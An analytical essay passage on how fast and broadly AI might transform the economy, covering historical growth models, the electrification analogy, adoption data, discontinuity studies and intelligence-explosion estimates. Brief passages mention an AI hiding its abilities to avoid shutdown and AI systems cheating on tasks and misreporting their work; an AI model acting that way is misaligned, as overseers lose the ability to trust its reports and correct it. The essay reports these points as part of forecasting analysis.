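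The range also depends on which of Hanson's two models we use. His other model adds four exponential terms and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It splits the Industrial Revolution into a mode that doubled every 58 years and a later one that doubles every 15. These speedups are much smaller than the one from foraging to farming, so the next doubling time could be anything from two or three weeks to four years. Hanson prefers the model with three modes because he can't find a natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. That is a sensible reason, but the case for weeks rather than years depends heavily on it.

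He also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-term model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry forty years too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed.

We can now run a test that Hanson couldn't. If the industrial mode overtook the farming mode in 2020, his formula puts that year's growth rate halfway between the two, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) shows a single doubling between 2000 and 2019. Growth has therefore fallen behind the three-mode model in the period when the model predicted it would speed up. This weakens the case for the 6.3-year doubling time on which the forecast of doubling within weeks is based, though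 it doesn't rule out a new mode.

Even the slowest growth in these forecasts would be a sudden change, though. An economy that doubles every four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with less than 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

The early data are a more serious problem. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the population figures behind much of this research and found most of them extremely unreliable. One widely used series, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks we know very little about how growth changed before then, and he suspects it was mostly a mess.

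### One smooth curve

If the modes partly result from bad data, growth may have been accelerating all along. The economist David Roodman studied this possibility with estimates of world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The first estimate, for 10,000 BC, is $1.6 billion, or four million people living on $400 a year each.

In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same as the economy gets bigger. In hyperbolic growth, it rises with the size of the economy:

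growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *y* is world product, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates *B* at about 0.55. With that value, each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last.

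The doubling times shrink so fast that an endless series of doublings fits into a limited period. If one doubling takes ten years, the next takes 6.8, the one after that 4.7, and all of them together take about 32 years, at which point the economy is infinite. Roodman's central estimate for that date is 2047.

An infinite economy is impossible, and people have made such forecasts before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. The predicted dates also vary widely. Hanson's hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, extrapolating from growth between about 500 and 1000 CE puts the explosion around 2100, while extrapolating from the preceding five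 centuries puts it between 1700 and 2000.

Roodman hoped that allowing for chance would soften the conclusion. He built a model in which random shocks, such as plagues or early inventions, change the course of history, and ran it thousands of times. In one run, the economy exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. But when he started from the economy of 2019, the chance that it would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He doesn't believe this figure literally, but takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could shrink dramatically as well as grow.

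His model also shows where a smooth curve fits badly. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820, actual output was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high relative to the model's predictions, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts. If output followed a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, the economy of 2019 would double in about nine years, whereas the previous doubling took nineteen.

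It is hard to say which description is better. Hanson's hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent, far worse than his three-mode model. But that model has eight adjustable numbers (a starting level and a growth rate for each mode, plus one for each transition), while a hyperbola has at most three, and more adjustable numbers nearly always give a closer fit. Christiano made this point in a reply to Garfinkel, adding that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly, and that this is the only period with good data. Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano, but he also wrote in a comment on Garfinkel's post that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

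Roodman went on to argue that this matters less than it seems, because growth through a series of modes also goes to infinity. If each mode is over a hundred times faster than the last, the mode after Hanson's next one could arrive within days and double in seconds. Both models do allow an explosion, but they differ in how much warning we would get. On a smooth curve, growth should speed up visibly for decades beforehand, which it has not done lately. A new mode could be too small to affect the totals until a few years before it took over.

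The reason growth accelerated in the past is probably more useful than the shape of the curve. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and anyone could use those ideas to produce more. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because companies can turn output into more computers, and computers that did research would produce more ideas. The loop would not return if AI could do only part of the work and the rest limited the pace. Garfinkel's alternative, that the Industrial Revolution was a single event with no long trend behind it, would make history weaker evidence for another explosion in growth. It wouldn't affect this argument, though, because the argument depends on what AI can do.

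### Why electricity took so long

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that AI may be as transformative as steam and electricity, but expects the full effect to take time. People who take this view usually cite the economic historian Paul David, who tried in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why productivity was growing so slowly even as computers spread widely. He found a precedent in the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

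Inventors had produced a practical light bulb by 1880. Twenty years later, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman, in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, that factories began installing motors in the 1880s but saw no big gains in productivity for another 30 or 40 years.

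The delay came from how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners who first switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and changed nothing else. According to David's account, which Buteau summarizes in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, this swap achieved almost nothing. The gains came when each machine got its own small motor, because factories then no longer needed the shafts. They could be light, single-story buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved through them.

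However, owners had little reason to pull down a sound steam-powered factory, so the new design spread largely as old plants wore out and firms built new ones. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity growth to the years after the First World War. The new factories needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker.

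Only some of these causes of delay apply to AI. Using a chatbot doesn't require laying cables to houses or pulling down factories, but people still have to work out which tasks to give it, how to check the results and who is responsible for mistakes, and they may have to redesign their jobs accordingly. So AI should spread faster than electricity, but probably more slowly than companies can release it.

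AI may affect growth differently from electricity. Electrification made factories more productive, but that source of growth ran out once most factories had made the change. Kishtainy notes that general-purpose technologies often bring a new "method of invention". If AI greatly speeds up research itself, it could keep raising the rate of growth, which would make it more like one of Hanson's growth modes than like electrification.

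### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor generalize the lesson of the dynamo. They use a standard theory that separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and they divide diffusion into early adoption and the slower adaptation of institutions. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, and the obstacles come from his later writing with Kapoor.

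| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation, or making products | An AI code editor | A capable model is not yet a useful product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organizations and laws have to change, often together |

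Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the chain with law firms. Training a better language model is an invention, and building a legal research tool with it is an innovation. Persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to take decades because of the last stage. Individuals usually change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas institutions may not change at all. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are well known. They also expect mistakes to do serious harm in the most important uses. They once collected about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A tool for detecting sepsis,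 a dangerous reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Learning by experiment is slow for a similar reason. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself in a few hours, but self-driving cars needed two decades because each improvement let engineers put them in only slightly harder traffic. New drugs and economic policies have to be tried on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may do that.

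These limits lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI that improved its own design would still run into them. For the same reason, a new model's performance shouldn't change how many people accept their view, a point they make about disappointing models in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. This makes their view hard to test with news about AI models, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

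### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious users, but that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse in July 2025. The company took Grok down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Their continued use suggests that society does not wait decades for software to become reliable before adopting it.

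In the second part of the reply, the AI Futures Project argues that people adopt language models easily because they can treat them like an assistant, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. A hospital needed meetings, a contract, specialists to install the sepsis tool and training for the staff before it could use it, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions.

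This is a strong reply to the argument about safety, since it shows people in a high-stakes profession taking up AI without waiting for approval. It is a weaker reply to David. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a plan changes very little about how the hospital runs, just as a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor changed little about the factory. A tool may be easy to adopt because it leaves everything else as it was, but the large gains from electricity came only when everything else changed. The comparison may still fail once AI can do the whole job, but we can't judge that from the adoption of today's chatbots.

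The two sides also disagree about whether the need for experience limits AI. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them in ten or twenty hours, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take the two decades that self-driving cars needed. The cars took longer because their software needed far more examples than a person does. If future AI learns from fewer examples, the need for experience will limit it less, though clinical trials will still have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

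### Counting users and counting hours

So far, each side of the debate over how fast AI is spreading has found adoption figures that support its view, largely because the figures measure different things.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's early growth does not prove that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology, as many people have claimed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they say this mostly reflected curiosity, and the next 100 million took roughly another year. They distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. In September 2025 they reported that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and were the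 most capable ones available.

With GPT-5, OpenAI then made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a success for product design, in line with their second stage. It also shows that a company can sometimes remove an obstacle for hundreds of millions of people in one update, without their having to learn anything, whereas electricity companies could not quickly rearrange their customers' factories.

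The spread of AI looks less dramatic when measured by hours of use than by number of users. A survey from August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent three years after the first mass-market models. But AI was used in just 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, because most people used it rarely. By the survey's estimate, this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that people get about a quarter more done in an hour with AI.

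AI adoption is still quick compared with that of electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power about twenty years after factories first installed them, while generative AI may have reached 3.5 percent of working hours within two years of ChatGPT's release. The two percentages measure different things, and most office desks already had a computer and an internet connection. Even so, a forecast that AI will take forty years because electricity did needs to account for AI's faster start.

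The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. Most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed how they shop. A politician's adviser could get a disastrous tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. The objection is true, but it makes the speed of diffusion harder for both sides to measure, because they would also have to know what people did with the chatbot's answers.

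Surveys of professions have the same problem. In one study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI too, but it counted the transcription of dictated notes. The share who used it to help with a diagnosis was about 12 percent in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. That is hard to reconcile with the 76 percent who used ChatGPT for clinical decisions in another survey, unless the two surveys asked about very different things or sampled very different doctors. A single figure for "use of AI" can therefore be used to support very different claims about how fast adoption is, and rewording a survey question can make use appear to change when it hasn't.

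If these early figures are a guide, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that wide use comes well before deep use, and the AI Futures Project seems right that wide use has come unusually fast. We can't infer much from either result about how long deep use will take. To estimate that, we would want to know whether firms that reorganized around AI, like the builders of single-floor factories before them, pulled ahead of firms that merely bought it.

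The AI Futures Project doesn't think its forecast depends on most firms, because the users who matter in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armies. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, which *AI 2027* had predicted for late 2026. But a contract shows only that an army intends to use AI, and armies are not known for reorganizing quickly, so this evidence is fairly weak.

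The argument for sudden change is much stronger for the AI companies themselves. They can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, their staff know its weaknesses, and no regulator has to approve it as a tool for writing code. Almost every cause of delay in David's account is weak there. If AI companies could speed up their own research a great deal, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not hold back the technology itself, though it would still limit much of what people could do with it.

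## How sudden: jumps, steep curves and AI research done by AI

AI research may well be the first thing that AI changes suddenly, because AI companies face few of the usual delays. "Suddenly" could mean a jump in a measured trend, a steep climb without a jump, or change that comes faster than institutions can respond. We can use past technologies to estimate how often trends jump. Whether AI progress will become very steep depends mostly on how much AI speeds up its own development, and we have little history from which to estimate that.

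### Jumps in past technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − years since the last value

Suppose the best machine reached 600 units five years ago, and the record had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. If a trend had been growing exponentially, the researchers extended an exponential curve instead of a straight line.

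AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, some of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora, and ended up with 38 trends. It called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the new value fell well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

| | All jumps | Robust jumps only |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
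| Jumps of at least 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps, because one event can show up in several trends.

So about a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, though the data often covered centuries. Ordinary trends probably jump less often, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. A technology's reputation for being revolutionary isn't a reliable sign of a jump. In a comment on the post *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a member of the investigation discussed eight technologies that both had covered. The post listed nearly all of them as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

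The two AI trends in the collection were fairly smooth. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, didn't reduce errors by that much either, but this comparison is weak because the contest had only existed for two years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looks for the causes of the large jumps. Nuclear weapons are the most famous example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. They used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a minimum amount of material to work, and took an enormous project to develop. Yudkowsky thinks AI will resemble nuclear weapons, which had no slightly worse version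 to give warning. But even this jump depends on the measure, since AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, put the speed of short messages about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is probably more relevant to AI. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest ocean crossing until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Steady progress in the speed and range of planes had led to a jump in the speed of ocean crossings. Similarly, an AI system that does 95 percent of a job still needs a person for the rest, so steady improvement could lead to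 a jump in the number of jobs AI can do alone. Such jumps can sometimes be predicted. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957.

Whether something counts as a jump can depend on which curve we extend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the growth of warships better. That hyperbola reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. Extending a hyperbola for AI could be similarly misleading.

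Grace also finds that the more basic change is often in the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. There was also a jump, but it mattered less than the faster progress that followed.

### Steep growth and Christiano's test

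People on both sides of the main debate expect AI research to speed up without a jump, but they disagree about how steep the curve will be. Narayanan and Kapoor think automation will gradually take a larger part in the research. The AI Futures Project also expects a gradual increase, and writes that "there are no discontinuities in our model". It compares its forecast to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

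Christiano's prediction of a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling gives us a test of steepness. He likewise expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The growth rates are:

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the current pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

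So even the "slow" path includes four years in which the whole world grows more than twice as fast as China did in 2013.

The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose each doubling of the economy takes three quarters as long as the last. Output would become infinite in a finite time, yet this growth would pass the test, because the four-year doubling ends about eight years before the one-year doubling begins. Smooth growth of this kind fails only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before. Someone can therefore accept Christiano's prediction and still expect an intelligence explosion. He mainly predicts a period of warning, in which governments can see what is happening and developers can test weaker systems.

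Yudkowsky doubts that world output would give much warning. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, he points out that regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, so that AI may add little to output before something much more powerful arrives. He has said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. An AI system that expected people to switch it off might also hide its abilities.

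Alexander also imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but people have no good way to measure it until afterwards.

These objections show that economic output is a poor gauge of AI progress, but not that progress will be fast. A company could automate most of its research inside its own data centres before the economy grew noticeably faster, so we would need to look at AI research for early evidence of an explosion.

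### How AI research could speed itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work too. Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether they would still take about 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip, as human engineers once did. Presumably they wouldn't, though they would still have to wait for factories. Christiano answers that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it, so the speed-up should build gradually.

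Better software could avoid the wait for factories, because a company can put it to work on the computers it already has. But as a field matures, good ideas also become harder to find. We can compare the two effects with a number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research anyone has done so far. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of computing power stays fixed:

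1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. The next doubling requires the same factor again, starting from a larger total, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one.
3. Meanwhile, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the one before.

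If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this gives:

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | about 9 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | just under 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | about 20 months |

When *r* is 1.5, an endless series of doublings would take only 1/(1 − 0.79), or about 4.8, times as long as the first doubling, so all the later ones would fit into about 3.8 times its length. Nothing real can double endlessly, so progress would hit some limit first. The model doesn't include that limit, so we can't use it to predict how far progress would go.

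*r* also doesn't measure how fast progress would be when AI took over the research, so even a feedback loop that fades can produce a couple of years of very fast change. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that soon after full automation, companies will be able to run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose this cut the time for a doubling from 4.5 months to one month, and *r* was only 0.8. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, but the first nine would still take about 20 months instead of 40.

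### The September 2026 estimate

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) used a similar model to estimate how fast progress could become. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

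Chan and colleagues first estimate how many researchers an AI company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, per day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do 20 million researcher-days of work per day. They allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, but it could easily cost more.

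Their model of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from adding labour in parallel, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They define *r* as *λ*/*β*, which matches the definition above exactly if *λ* is 1. For other values, progress still accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, but the simpler formula for doubling times no longer holds: each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last.

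They take the values of these quantities from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, *λ* was 1.40 and *β* was 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. After nine doublings, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace for training efficiency, all nine would take about 17 months. By the end, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

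A *λ* of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers working on the same problems at the same time often duplicate each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that economists usually take *λ* to be at most 1. If we set it to 1 and keep *r* the same, each doubling takes about 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still extremely fast, so the result doesn't depend much on the high *λ*.

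It depends much more on *r*, which is very uncertain. The 90 percent ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Companies also used rapidly growing amounts of computing power during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true *r* is lower. The transformer, the design behind current language models, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who published papers in a field, which could bias the result either way.

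Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, so we don't know whether they hold when progress is many times faster. The calculation also starts from today's pace, but a workforce of millions would probably complete the first doubling in much less than 4.5 months. So 17 months is a useful illustration of what an *r* of about 1.4 would mean, but a poor forecast.

It is also unclear what *A* should measure. Ord observes that models like this describe an explosion in efficiency or labour, because they count how many AI researchers a company can run, not how intelligent each one is. A million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would have. If AI also became more intelligent, the model could underestimate how much AI would achieve.

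### Ideas, computing power and training time

Diminishing returns are already part of *r*, so they aren't a separate reason to reject estimates above 1. But those estimates describe the past, and *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Narayanan and Kapoor add that more research doesn't always produce more new ideas. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but a study of over a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble catching on in fields that publish more. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research could get stuck on established ideas in this way. It's not known whether AI researchers would cluster around the same ideas, as human researchers do, but a million copies of one model might well do so.

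Scarce computing power seems to be a more serious objection. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a fixed amount of computing power limits how many tests they can run. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the same computers could run more of them.

This reply works only if experiments can stay small. Suppose an experiment must use 1 percent as much computing as the largest training run to show whether an idea will work at that scale. A company with fixed computing power can then run the same number of experiments however efficient its algorithms become. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest models.

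Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. But small experiments may miss ideas that help only in large models, such as the transformer. Companies know which of their small experiments were misleading, so they could probably do more than outsiders to settle how reliable such experiments are.

Training text could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. Much AI research has the same advantage, since an AI system can change training code and see whether it runs faster. In biology, it might have to wait weeks for cells to grow. An explosion could therefore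 begin in AI research and reach other sciences more slowly. How comprehensive the change would be depends partly on how much the slowest tasks would hold back the rest.

Time is another limit, since training a leading model can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. If every improvement required a new training run of the current length, each run would soon have to produce several doublings to keep that pace.

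Ord has worked out that such delays can keep an explosion from reaching infinite progress by a fixed date. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If it has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of improvements fit in before that date. Progress can become infinite by then only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, whereas only two fit if every round takes two years.

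Ord's result matters even though most researchers who use these models don't believe in infinite progress, because it shows that the time needed to produce each generation of AI can limit how fast progress goes. With a fixed generation time, capabilities could still grow faster than exponentially if the improvement from each round kept getting larger. But they would grow in steps, and people could examine the latest system during the pauses. Developers may be able to shorten these pauses by improving a model after its main training run or by using better algorithms to make training quicker, though it isn't clear how far either approach can go. Regulators could keep the pauses from shrinking too much if they were willing to slow progress down.

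### Measured progress so far

If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, we would expect capability trends to steepen. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the length at which an AI system fails half the time. Chan and colleagues note that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The trend is becoming harder to follow, however, because METR wrote in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and the best system it had measured had already reached that length.

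The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different tests, has no such ceiling yet. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

Progress seems to have sped up in 2024, but AI systems doing research are unlikely to have been the main cause, because in January 2025 they wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved. By May 2026 they wrote over 80 percent, and progress on the index had not visibly sped up again. This is evidence against the view that progress will soon become much faster once AI writes most of the code. It isn't decisive, because an extra point on the index may represent a larger improvement at the top of the scale than at the bottom, and writing code is only part of research.

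Anthropic has also tried to measure that wider share. It reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. This is a remarkable increase for five months, even though Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. But if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35 percent faster.

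Other evidence also suggests that AI can do real research. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. In some situations, AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But they also cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some observers see evidence like this as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as a sign of better tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

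The two readings differ on whether AI's contribution could sustain itself. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues studied when AI systems would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, AI had not reached that threshold, but newer systems were probably getting close. The futurist and writer Ramez Naam is much less convinced. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

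Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement because they don't know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report these figures. The evidence so far seems to fit an AI industry that is automating its work quickly but not yet improving AI much faster. If automation continues at this pace and *r* is above 1, AI progress could become much faster within a few years, and public data might not show the change until it was well under way.

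### Faster than institutions can respond

Change can happen faster than institutions can adapt, even without a jump or an *r* above 1. Seventeen months is a long time for a software company, but many legislatures would need longer than that to pass a complicated law. How sudden a change is in this sense depends on what people have to do in response.

Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines, both of which AI could help design. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. In computer security, AI could help defenders about as quickly as it helped attackers, though organisations may be slow to install the fixes. The same speed of AI progress could therefore be manageable in one field and too fast in another.

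Institutions can also prepare by deciding which measurements would trigger a response and who has the authority to pause a company's research. A government that had already done this might act within days, while one that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion before drafting rules would probably be too late, even if AI progress were fairly smooth. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend making plans in advance and putting them into effect as evidence comes in. This would be worthwhile even if Naam turned out to be right about the feedback loop, since AI progress is already fast compared with the pace of most lawmaking.

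## How comprehensive: what AI reaches and what holds it back

AI research could speed up enormously while farms, hospitals and building sites changed little. How comprehensive the change is depends on how many tasks AI can do (breadth of capability), how many it does (breadth of use) and how much each activity changes (depth). One of these can be high while another is low. Nearly every dentist got a telephone, for example, but went on filling teeth in much the same way. Early surveys found that people used AI in many kinds of work, but for only a small part of their hours. The range of tasks AI can do has grown much faster than its use.

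### Tests built from paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs, and took people 28.9 hours on average. An AI system receives the brief and its accompanying files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's, and count it as a success if it meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six.

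The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) says that by November Anthropic was reporting 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score has therefore doubled roughly every three months. That pace can't last much longer, because the score would reach 100 percent in about four more months.

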